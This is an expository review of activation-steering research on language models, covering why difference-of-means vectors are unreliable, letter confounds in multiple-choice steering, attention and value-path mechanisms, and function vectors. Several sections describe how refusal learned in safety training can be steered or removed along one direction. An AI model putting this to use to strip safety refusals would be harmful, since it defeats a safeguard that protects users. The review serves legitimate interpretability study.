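If averaging loses whatever varies, steering should work best where the differences between paired examples agree. Research on this began when Tan and co-workers found in 2024 that vectors with the intended effect on average had the opposite effect on many individual questions, according to Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Part of the cause was that the models were biased towards certain answer tokens, such as A over B, even when the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen 14B Chat, which suggests that the behaviour or its dataset matters more than the model.

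In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason steering is unreliable in the examples used to build the vectors. They computed a vector for each of 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, using 250 pairs of examples per behaviour. They then gave Llama 2 7B Chat 500 new questions per behaviour, each with two possible answers, and measured how much the vector raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour relative to the other. The average effect was positive, but the vector had the opposite effect in about a third of cases. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

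The measure of agreement was the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. This is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Behaviours with a higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

The thesis also reports the average length of the differences divided by the length of their mean, a measure that corresponds closely to the two-dimensional example. This ratio is never less than 1, is almost exactly 1 for the first row of the example, and grows without limit as the differences cancel. It was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. If the differences have similar lengths, a ratio of 2 means an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, and a ratio of 4 means about 0.25. Even the best vectors in this test therefore lost about half the length of a typical difference. The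 differences were of similar length for easy and hard behaviours, so the higher ratio for hard behaviours came mainly from variation in direction.

Agreement compares each pair's difference with the vector. Braun and colleagues also measured how well the vector separates the two sets of examples. They projected every activation onto the line through the two means and computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

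where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two sets along the line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 units apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and many positive examples lie among the negative ones. Higher values also went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

Braun's thesis reports that a trained classifier could separate the two sets for a hard-to-steer behaviour, along a different direction from the steering vector. This does not show that the activations contain a clean direction that the average misses, because Braun tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations used to train it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points along some direction, whatever they represent.

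*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the test to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Its main measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets of examples. In every model, this ratio had a correlation of between 0.69 and 0.82 with steerability, which is how much the preference for the matching answer rises per unit of steering strength. Agreement between the differences correlated with steerability nearly as strongly.

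Some of this correlation may come from the method itself. Bhattarai and Alhanai add each vector at its original length, so a longer vector shifts the activations more at the same steering strength, and length also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. But length can't explain all of the correlation, because cosine similarity does not depend on length and still predicts steerability. Length alone also doesn't easily explain the share of reversed answers in the earlier study.

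Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion. Over their 50 behaviours, the correlation between the separation of the examples and the success of steering was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. The studies measured different things, however:

| Study | Measure of the examples | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector | Change in preference between two answers | Significant |
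| Braun and colleagues | Gap between the means, divided by the spread | Change in preference between two answers | Significant |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared gap, divided by the total variance | Change in preference per unit of strength | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Bas and Novak | Gap, without dividing by the spread | Judge's score for the steered text | −0.045 |

Bas and Novak describe their gap inconsistently, first as a difference between activations and then as a difference between trait scores. They don't divide it by the spread of the examples in either case. They also compare the gap with the score of the steered text rather than with how much steering raised that score, so a behaviour that the model shows without steering would count as a success.

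A result from Bhattarai and Alhanai helps reconcile the findings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak steered, the squared gap between the means alone had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability on the personality datasets. Dividing it by the variance raised the correlation to 0.70. So, at least in this model, a large gap is a poor guide to steerability if the examples are also widely scattered. The two studies don't fully agree, since the rank correlation for the gap alone was 0.49 in Bhattarai and Alhanai's data and −0.12 in Bas and Novak's. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the gap alone predicted steerability fairly well.

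The results therefore don't clearly conflict, but Bas and Novak's finding still deserves some weight. They judged free text, and their targets included formats and public figures, whereas the positive results come from multiple-choice questions about attitudes, beliefs and safety. Agreement and separation may not predict success outside such questions. Computing the signal-to-noise ratio for the same 50 behaviours would test this directly.

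The evidence that averaging is the cause is also correlational. Bhattarai and Alhanai went further by using artificial activations, where they knew the concept's true direction because they had put it there. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the average difference followed the true direction. This shows that scatter can spoil the estimate of a direction that exists, but not that real behaviours have one. None of these studies measures agreement for required strings or for mappings such as country to capital, where the predictions of the averaging account are clearest.

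High agreement among the differences means that the examples share something, but not necessarily the intended behaviour. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of building the pairs. Some added an instruction or five worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in the positive prompts and discouraged it in the negative ones. They found that this made the differences agree much more, so that for most behaviours ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full set. Yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and between 29 and 43 per cent of answers still moved the wrong way. A likely reason is that the same instruction precedes every question, so its wording adds the same shift to every difference.

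### When the examples share the wrong thing

If the examples are multiple-choice questions and the answer with the property always has the same letter, averaging keeps the letter along with the meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the letter from the meaning by building a vector with one assignment of letters and testing it with other assignments. They call this cross-encoding evaluation.

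Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built the vectors with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so a vector from taboo to expected could encode either the change in meaning or the change from A to C. In one of the tests, A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering with the vector should then push the model towards A if it encodes the meaning, but still towards C if it encodes the letter.

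On average over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors mostly shifted preference towards the original letter rather than the original meaning. With the original assignment, steering shifted preference towards the target answer by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. Under the five other assignments, the shift was 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letter and −0.97 to 2.18 towards the original meaning.

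The researchers also shuffled the rows and renamed the options X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. A vector built to favour C then favoured Z or 3, though less strongly, and its effect did not depend mainly on the row. It had picked up the label's place in its series. Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception in this wider test, because its vectors followed an option's meaning more than its letter.

Two further experiments traced the effect to the model's preparation for answering. When Gao and colleagues took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the prompt listed the answer options, the shift towards the original letter fell by 98.3 per cent. They also found the directions in which a small change to the activation most affects the logits of the answer letters. The part of the steering vector along these directions made up 15.4 per cent of its squared length but produced 96.3 per cent of the effect.

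Averaging kept the letter, as the formula implies, because the examples shared it. Bhattarai and Alhanai avoid this by assigning the letters at random for each question, so the letter becomes part of the remainders that cancel. Gao and colleagues' result therefore shows a risk of using unbalanced examples, but it does not show that every vector from multiple-choice questions encodes a letter.

The effect also varied with the task and the layer. Vectors for judging whether one sentence follows from another mostly followed the letter, again with Qwen as the exception. Vectors for Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that labels actions as bad, ok or good, followed the meaning. Gao and colleagues attribute this to differences between tasks, but they steered at middle layers on that dataset and about three quarters of the way through the network on the other two. On NormBank, steering halfway through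 the network instead gave meaning a slight advantage over the letter, so the layer may explain some of the difference between the datasets. Most steering work uses middle layers, so it may be less affected by this problem.

A vector that favours C whatever the letter means also promotes one exact token. Averaging preserved that token because every relevant example shared it. Averaging therefore keeps what is constant across the examples, whether or not it is broad. A tone is often constant, and a short string can be too if the researcher records the activations just before the model writes it. An answer that depends on the input varies between examples, so averaging does not keep it.

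Multiple-choice scores can also be a poor guide to how a vector affects free text. Gao and colleagues applied the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector strongly shifted the models toward the refusing answer when they chose between two letters, but it did not make their written answers more likely to refuse. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score. These results add to the doubt about whether agreement predicts success in free text.

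### Different vectors with similar effects

Even a vector that changes free text as intended need not point along the model's own representation of the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors have the same effect, so behaviour alone can't identify the right one. For a small steering strength α, the logits change approximately by

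αJv

where J is a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each logit to each number in the activation. If J sends some vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ change the logits equally, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. Any multiple of v₀ works as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The argument holds only if J has directions that don't affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94 per cent of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B have no effect on the output. They base this on how activations vary over 200 prompts, but 200 prompts can span at most 200 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The estimate shows which directions the activations varied along, not whether pushing an activation along the others would change the output.

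Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and then added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. Classifiers gave the texts nearly the same trait scores with and without the added vector. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers usually treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. However, the added vectors had length 1, and the steering vectors may have been much longer, in which case the addition would have had little effect.

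They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the texts scored about the same. This could mean that many directions raise sentiment equally, or that neither vector changed it much at that strength. Braun and colleagues provide better support for the general claim. Their vectors from different types of prompt had similar average effects, although their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07.

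Some of those low similarities arose because the model had already received the answer letter in some prompts but was about to produce it in others. Braun and colleagues suggest that these two states involve different computations. The difference is also relevant to required strings. Vectors with the same average effect did not always help with the same questions, and for some types of prompt, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

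A test of the logits suggests that the equivalence is much weaker for exact outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of matched length and measured how far the next-token logits moved. The change was between 54 and 105 per cent of the change caused by steering, so the two vectors were far from interchangeable in their effect on the logits. This matters for exact outputs because a required string depends on the logits of particular tokens, whereas two texts can be equally formal with few words in common. But the measurement combines changes over the whole vocabulary, so it does not show whether the tokens of any particular string became more or less likely.

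## How an added vector changes the model's output

A steering vector can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Because no layer overwrites the residual stream, part of the vector reaches the last matrix unchanged, where it raises some logits and lowers others. Attention heads and MLPs also take the vector as input and add something to the stream in response. The direct effect is the same for every prompt, which suits a cheerful tone but makes some input-output mappings impossible. Much of what attention adds is also nearly the same for every prompt.

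### The direct effect on the logits

The matrix that produces the logits has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Call the row for token t u_t, and the last token's final activation h. The logit of t is then u_t · h. If a researcher adds αv at the last layer, the logit becomes

u_t · (h + αv) = u_t · h + α(u_t · v)

The added term does not contain h, so it is the same for every prompt.

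Suppose a model prefers Paris to Tokyo by 3 logits when the question is about France, and Tokyo to Paris by 3 logits when it is about Japan. A researcher wants one vector that swaps the two answers. Steering adds the same number to the gap between Paris and Tokyo in both questions:

c = α(u_Paris − u_Tokyo) · v

To get Tokyo for France, c has to be below −3. To get Paris for Japan, it has to be above 3. No number is both, so a constant shift can make the answers the same but can't exchange them:

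| Shift c | France: Paris minus Tokyo | Answer for France | Japan: Paris minus Tokyo | Answer for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | Tokyo | −7 | Tokyo |
| 0 | 3 | Paris | −3 | Tokyo |
| 4 | 7 | Paris | 1 | Paris |

Most models also normalise the final activation, dividing it by its size, before they compute the logits. This changes the size of each gap between logits but not which answer has the higher logit, so the swap remains impossible.

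A cheerful tone needs no such reversal. Suppose the logit for "lovely" is 2 below that for "grim" after "The weather was", and the logit for "delicious" is 1 below that for "bland" after "The soup was". A vector that raises the logits of cheerful words by 3 puts "lovely" and "delicious" ahead. The same vector works in both sentences because the model's original logits already favor the cheerful word that fits each one. The vector also raises "delicious" after "The weather was", but the word's original logit there is so low that it remains unlikely.

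The softmax adds to this effect, because the same increase in a word's logit raises its probability most when the word was already plausible. Raising the logit by 3 multiplies the word's odds by e³, or about 20. A word with a probability of 20 per cent rises to 83 per cent, while a word at 0.1 per cent rises only to 2 per cent.

Adding a constant vector can also favour one fixed word. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that adding a token's own row u_t to the last hidden layer makes that token more likely. The paper also reports that when various steering vectors were projected onto the vocabulary, the nearest tokens were often related to the target behaviour. Stolfo and colleagues saw something similar in their vectors for required words.

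### A fixed word at the right moment

The formula also has no term for position in the text. A vector strong enough to make the model produce "hooray" should therefore make it repeat "hooray" as well, unless the model's own logit for the word falls after the first use.

Rare words should be harder still. If a model gives a word a probability of one in a million at the place where it fits best, the word needs a shift of about 14 logits to reach 50 per cent. The same shift would bring it to nearly 50 per cent at every other step where it was almost as likely, so there may be no strength at which the word appears once and then stops. This could partly explain why difference-of-means vectors scored near zero on SteerEval's rare wording, but it is an inference from the formula, and SteerEval does not test it.

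The closest evidence comes from *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), in which Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning by rewarding correct answers, with one vector at one layer in each run. A vector at the last layer can act only through the direct effect, because no later layer processes it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. Most of its effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

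The vector raised "To" at every step, but the probability changed mostly at the first generated token. This is probably because "To" was already a plausible first word and an unlikely later one, so the model determined when the vector had an effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and the vector helped much less. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps because it cannot limit its influence to one position. They did not test this explanation separately, but it follows from the formula. A required word that could plausibly appear in many places would be a harder test than an opening word.

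### From a middle layer to the output

When researchers steer at a middle layer, the vector's direct effect is only part of the change. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies a vector that makes a model backtrack, or stop to reconsider its reasoning. The researchers projected the vector onto the vocabulary and found that a direct push towards words such as "wait" could not explain the backtracking. Cheng and colleagues had a similar result with refusal. Two of their vectors did not point towards meaningful words when projected directly, although the contributions of individual attention heads did.

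The later layers therefore transform the change made by the added vector, but its direction remains partly consistent across tokens. Sinii and colleagues measured how steering at one layer changed each token's activation at every later layer, and compared this with the average change over all tokens. In Qwen, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added, then fell but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the end. By the final layer, vectors trained at different earlier layers produced average changes with similarities of at least 0.75 to one another. Treating the effect as a constant shift is thus a reasonable first approximation for these vectors, which were trained for a single purpose in mathematics.

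Treating the added vector as a constant push is only an approximation, though. The effects that Braun and colleagues measured varied widely from question to question, and some were reversed. A constant push could also produce reversals, because a push towards the letter A counts as a reversal whenever B is the right answer. But if the two options are always A and B, a constant push can produce only two values, one for each assignment of letters. Wide variation beyond those two values has to come from how later layers respond to the particular question. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) showed that such responses can produce different answers from a single type of edit. They edited an intermediate result that the model then used in its next calculation.

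### The effect through attention

Suppose a researcher adds αv at every position. Leaving out normalisation, the output of an attention head at token i becomes

Σ a_ij (x_j + αv) W_OV = Σ a_ij x_j W_OV + αv W_OV

The last term has no attention score in it because the scores a_ij add up to 1. The head therefore adds exactly one copy of αv W_OV, however it distributes its attention. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens give the same contribution as scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

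Sinii and colleagues derive this result without normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues extend it to include normalisation. A model divides each token's activation by the activation's size before passing it to an attention head, so a token with a large activation passes on a smaller share of the added vector. The size of the vector's contribution to the head's output therefore depends somewhat on which tokens the head attends to, but its direction does not. Cheng and colleagues call this contribution the head's steering value vector.

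The result depends on adding the vector at every token. If a researcher adds it only at token k, the head scales the vector's contribution by the attention weight a_ik, so the contribution is large only when the head attends strongly to that token. Contrastive activation addition adds the vector only after the prompt, so the contribution grows with the share of attention on the answer.

Steering can also change the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, the score between the current token i and an earlier token j becomes

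(x_i + αv) W_QK (x_j + αv)ᵀ = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ + αx_i W_QK vᵀ + αv W_QK x_jᵀ + α²v W_QK vᵀ

Two of the three added terms do not contain x_j, so they change the score of every earlier token by the same amount. As *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) points out, this leaves the softmax output unchanged. Only αv W_QK x_jᵀ can move attention from one token to another. It favours some kinds of earlier token over others by an amount that does not depend on the current token. In real models this is approximate, because of normalisation and because the scores also depend on the distance between tokens.

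By this reasoning, a vector added at every position can make a head attend more to a whole category of tokens, such as numbers or names. It is much less suited to making the head attend to different names depending on which person the question is about. The algebra doesn't give the size of the bonus for a typical steering vector, so finding it requires an experiment.

### The circuits behind refusal steering

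Cheng and colleagues ran such an experiment for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections from the output of one component to the input of a later one, and looked for the connections that carry the effect of steering.

Researchers ran the model on the same text with and without the vector. At each step of the answer, they noted which token the steered and unsteered models each preferred. Where these differed, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the steered preference, and averaged the estimates over many answers. They assembled the most important connections into a circuit, and tested it by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value.

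About 10 per cent of the connections recovered 85 per cent of the effect on the logits. This was 900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The rest recovered almost none of it on their own. Steering refusal therefore depends on a limited part of the network, although a circuit of this size is still far from simple.

In Gemma and Llama, the researchers repeated the search with two trained steering vectors. The three vectors in each model pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. A circuit found with one vector carried most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice as large carried less than 10 per cent of the effect. This gives a more concrete reason why different vectors can have similar effects, which is that they can act through the same components.

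The most important connections led mainly to the value path, the MLPs and the final readout. Almost none led to the queries and keys, from which a head computes its attention scores. To check this, Cheng and colleagues disabled one route at a time and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared. To disable the route through the attention scores, they ran the model without steering at each step, saved the scores, and ran it again with steering but using the saved scores. The vector could then still affect the rest of the computation, but it could not change which tokens the heads attended to. They froze the value path in the same way.

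The table shows what percentage of the steering effect each change removed. The figure for each model is the average over two test sets, one for steering towards refusal and one for steering away from it.

| What the researchers disabled | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention scores | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
| Changes in the value path | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64.00 |
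| The vector's direct contribution to the value path | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention scores at their unsteered values only slightly reduced the steering effect in all of the models. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the routes overlap. For example, a head's output in one layer changes what an MLP computes in the next.

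The direct contribution to the value path is the αv W_OV term from the derivation, with normalisation included. Removing it reduced the steering effect by 47 per cent, nearly three quarters of the reduction from freezing the whole value path. The rest of that reduction comes from changes that earlier heads and MLPs made to the activations. A large part of the refusal steering effect therefore comes from a contribution whose direction is the same for every prompt. This makes refusal well suited to a fixed vector, since the model has already processed the request and can decline without finding any particular word in it.

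The study covers one behaviour, refusal, and one steering layer in each model. Cheng and colleagues chose the layer that worked best for the difference-of-means vector, and they used only that vector in the ablations. They did not examine in detail what the MLPs do, although removing the vector's direct contribution to them weakened steering almost as much as removing it from the value path. They warn that some findings may be specific to refusal.

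Sinii and colleagues' experiments with vectors for mathematics provide some support from a different behaviour. In Qwen, adding the second-to-last layer's vector only to the value computation of one head in the final layer recovered the full gain in accuracy. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head had little effect. In Llama, no single head explained the gain, but about 70 per cent of it remained when the vector skipped the attention step. These vectors had only one layer left to pass through, so the experiments can't show whether a vector added at a middle layer would change attention in later layers.

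### Whether refusal is one direction or several

Refusal may be unusually easy to steer, but only in one of its forms. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals that come from a model's safety training with refusals that come from an instruction to decline every request. The two kinds of refusal can be worded almost identically.

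For each kind, they looked for the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control. They counted control as reliable if adding the directions produced refusals, removing them from the activations suppressed refusals, and the text stayed coherent. If a behaviour needs t directions, control should improve up to t and then level off. The researchers tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and used three methods to extract them from 200 contrasting pairs.

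One direction was enough to steer refusals learned in safety training, and adding more helped little. Different extraction methods produced three distinct directions in Qwen and two in Llama that worked about equally well. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that dissimilar vectors share a circuit.

Removing five directions was not enough to suppress refusal in general. Llama still refused, and although the removal had an effect in Qwen, it also made the text much less coherent. Removing the direction for safety refusals did little to reduce refusals that the prompt had asked for. These instructed refusals share the wording of safety refusals, so wording alone can't explain why safety refusals are easy to steer.

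One possible explanation is that an instruction to refuse everything stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every step. Removing a direction at middle layers may not block every path by which the instruction affects the answer. Wang and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

Their comparison also has a weakness. They took the activations for safety refusals at the end of the request, just before the model answers, but took those for general refusal at the end of a finished answer. As with required words, activations from after the behaviour may be the wrong ones for producing or preventing it. The two kinds of refusal may therefore differ less than the results suggest, and repeating the test with activations from the end of an instructed prompt would help to settle this.

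Using several directions does not remove the limit in the Paris and Tokyo example either. If the researcher fixes the strength of each direction in advance, five directions add up to one vector, which shifts the activations in the same way for every prompt at the point where it is added. More directions give the researcher more vectors to choose from, but the chosen vector still does not depend on the input.

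### Tasks that depend on where the model looks

A model can't do some tasks without the right attention scores. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to". Certain heads copy an earlier name to the output. Other heads change the queries of these copying heads so that they attend to "Anna" instead of the repeated name, "Ben". If Anna gives the book instead, the same copying heads have to copy "Ben", so the right answer depends on which name they attend to.

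If steering generally works mainly through the value path, as it does for refusal, then fixed vectors should be poor at tasks like copying a name. A vector could make "Anna" more likely everywhere, but that would give the wrong answer whenever the correct name is "Ben". Several experiments test parts of this hypothesis, but no one has repeated the ablations of Cheng and colleagues on a name-copying task.

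In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) show that the effect of steering can depend on how it changes attention scores. They used Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The model read a list of people who hand on a letter and had to say who held it after a given number of transfers. Steering the activations between passes let it follow eight transfers, which it could not do without steering. With full steering, it answered 251 of 256 questions correctly. When they copied only the attention scores of 16 heads from the steered run into an unsteered one, it still answered 248 correctly. When they put unsteered scores into the steered run, it answered none correctly. Copying only the values, instead of the scores, also gave no correct answers.

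This is almost the reverse of the result for refusal. However, the intervention multiplied each activation by a trained matrix instead of adding a fixed vector, so the change depended on the activation. The experiment shows that finding the right place in a text can require changes in attention scores, but it does not show that a fixed vector cannot make them.

Fixed vectors can move attention. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) built a vector for models that process both sound and text by contrasting an instruction to focus on the meaningful part of a recording with one to focus on all of it. Adding the vector to the residual stream at each step of the answer shifted the models' attention to different moments in the recording. This fits the derivation, in which a fixed vector can give one kind of token a bonus over others.

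Steering can also reduce accuracy by shifting attention away from the few tokens the model relies on. Luo and colleagues found this when they added a fixed vector directly to the queries, which affects the output only through the attention scores. In one example, the steered model wrote that a problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did. They also tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could find a fact hidden in a text of about 16,000 tokens while they steered it to put its answer in quotation marks. Steering reduced accuracy from 97.8 per cent to 72.6 per cent. When they removed the part of the vector that drew attention away from important tokens, accuracy recovered to 88.2 per cent.

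That result is compatible with the refusal study because the two methods add the vector in different places. Luo and colleagues chose queries because the effect on attention is easy to isolate there, and they leave the residual stream to later work. Their result still shows why an exact answer that the model has to look up in a long text is easier to disrupt than a tone. A small loss of attention to the one relevant sentence can change the answer, whereas the cheerfulness of a text does not depend on any single sentence.

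*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of copying. The researchers gave models a question together with a sentence that contained a false answer. For example, the question might ask which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the sentence might say the Americas instead of Antarctica. The model can copy the false answer from the sentence or recall the true one from its training. The researchers averaged activations over thousands of examples in which the sentence was relevant to the question, and over matching examples in which it was not. The difference between the two averages gave them one vector for choosing between copying and recall.

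The vector could steer the models towards either their memory or the prompt. On the PopQA question set, the models gave the true answer almost 0 per cent of the time when a convincing sentence contradicted it. Steering towards recall raised this to 66 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, but only to 25 per cent in the smaller OLMo 2 1B. When the prompt instead contained a sentence that models tend to ignore, steering the other way made them copy the false answer at rates that peaked between 15 and 46 per cent, depending on the model. The score counts only exact matches, and the right output differs from question to question. A fixed vector can still make a model copy a particular name because the prompt supplies the name, and the vector only has to make the model rely on the prompt over its memory.

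The position of the added vector mattered most for recall. The vector restored the true answer only when the researchers added it at the tokens of the false answer. In Gemma, attention then moved away from the false answer and towards the subject of the question, such as Elkhorn Ridge. Adding the vector elsewhere changed attention less. The derivation suggests that this is because a vector at a single token changes that token's score relative to all the others, so the softmax does not cancel the effect. But the researchers had to know which token to choose, and the vector does not contain that information.

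Copying was easier to induce. It needed a tenth of the strength, and it worked whether the vector was added at the false answer, at the subject or at the last token of the prompt. The experiment therefore counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a fixed vector cannot induce copying at all. It doesn't test the harder case of Anna and Ben, because the inserted sentence contained only one answer to copy, so the vector did not have to select between two.

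*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) studies how models keep track of what belongs with what, using prompts that say, for example, which box contains coffee and which contains a stone. The models encode the order of the boxes largely along one direction in their activations, and changing the activations along that direction makes the models answer with the contents of a different box.

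A swap requires adding a vector for one question and subtracting it for the other. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention on prompts with two such pairs. When the question is about the first pair, the researchers subtract the average activation for questions about the first pair and add the average for questions about the second, which amounts to adding a vector v. When the question is about the second pair, they add −v instead, so they have to know which question the prompt asks. If they added v for both questions, we would expect the model to answer from the second pair each time, just as a single shift in the logits gives Paris for both France and Japan.

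## When a vector makes the model carry out a precise task

A model that answers with antonyms has to swap the words in each pair, giving "cold" for "hot" and "hot" for "cold". A constant shift in the logits can't do this, for the same reason it can't exchange Paris and Tokyo. Even so, Todd and colleagues found a single vector that makes GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, give the right antonym 48 per cent of the time. Similar vectors make models produce plurals, past tenses and capital cities. These answers are exact and differ from input to input, so they are the main evidence against the claim that steering works only for style and tone. Most likely, the vector determines which task the model does, and the model's own circuits supply the answer.

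### How researchers make task vectors and function vectors

Both kinds of vector come from prompts with worked examples. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow", so it must have inferred from the examples that the task is to name a colour. Hendel and colleagues tested whether a single activation is enough to transfer this task to a new prompt. They put a dummy input, "Plum", after the examples and saved the final arrow's activation at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one. In this second run, information about the examples could come only from the saved activation, which did not depend on "Corn".

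The tests covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector in place of the examples, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of their accuracy, against 10 to 20 per cent with neither. A task vector could also override examples of a different task. When the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past, but the vector came from examples of verbs changing to their "-ing" form, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

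Todd and colleagues first averaged the activation of the last token over many antonym prompts and added this average to GPT-J at layer 12, which produced the right antonym 24 per cent of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They recorded each head's average output, ā, over prompts that demonstrate the task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated anything, and set one head's output at a time to its average. The causal effect of a head is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

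effect = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and selected the heads with the highest values. For GPT-J they kept 10 of its 448 heads, and for Llama 2 70B 100 of 5,120. Summing these heads' averages gives the function vector for task t:

v_t = Σ (over selected heads) ā_t

The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. They attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a selection method that takes less compute. It ranks heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from their usual output.

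Without examples, GPT-J averaged 5.5 per cent accuracy on six tasks, and with function vectors it averaged 57.5 per cent. Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These scores count only inputs that the model gets right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with an antonym, but with the vector it did so 68 per cent of the time. A vector for translating single words into French sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French.

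Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that the vector triggers a computation instead of pushing towards particular words. The first is the argument about swapping antonyms, although task vectors fail on some other two-way mappings. The second is that the effect almost disappears when they add the vector at late layers, where a direct push on the logits would still work. For the third, they built vectors that promote the same top 100 words as the function vector. These replacements produced antonyms only 5 per cent of the time, but they produced capitals 58 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for the original. Promoting the names of capital cities is therefore often enough when the country is already in the prompt, so this third argument is much stronger for antonyms than for capitals.

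### Functional and behavioural tasks

*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes precise tasks from broad behaviour. It compares function vectors with in-context vectors, which summarise the difference in activations between paired examples and are applied at every layer and token. The paper gives the number of tasks as seven but lists six. Four are functional: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising the first letter of a word. The two behavioural tasks are making toxic sentences harmless and turning negative reviews into positive text.

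Most of the tests used the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Function vectors scored higher on all four functional tasks, while in-context vectors did better on both behavioural ones. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs for three of the tasks. The results for toxic sentences come from the base version.

| Task | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 28.8 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
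| Make a review positive | 23.8 | 15.4 | 86.5 |
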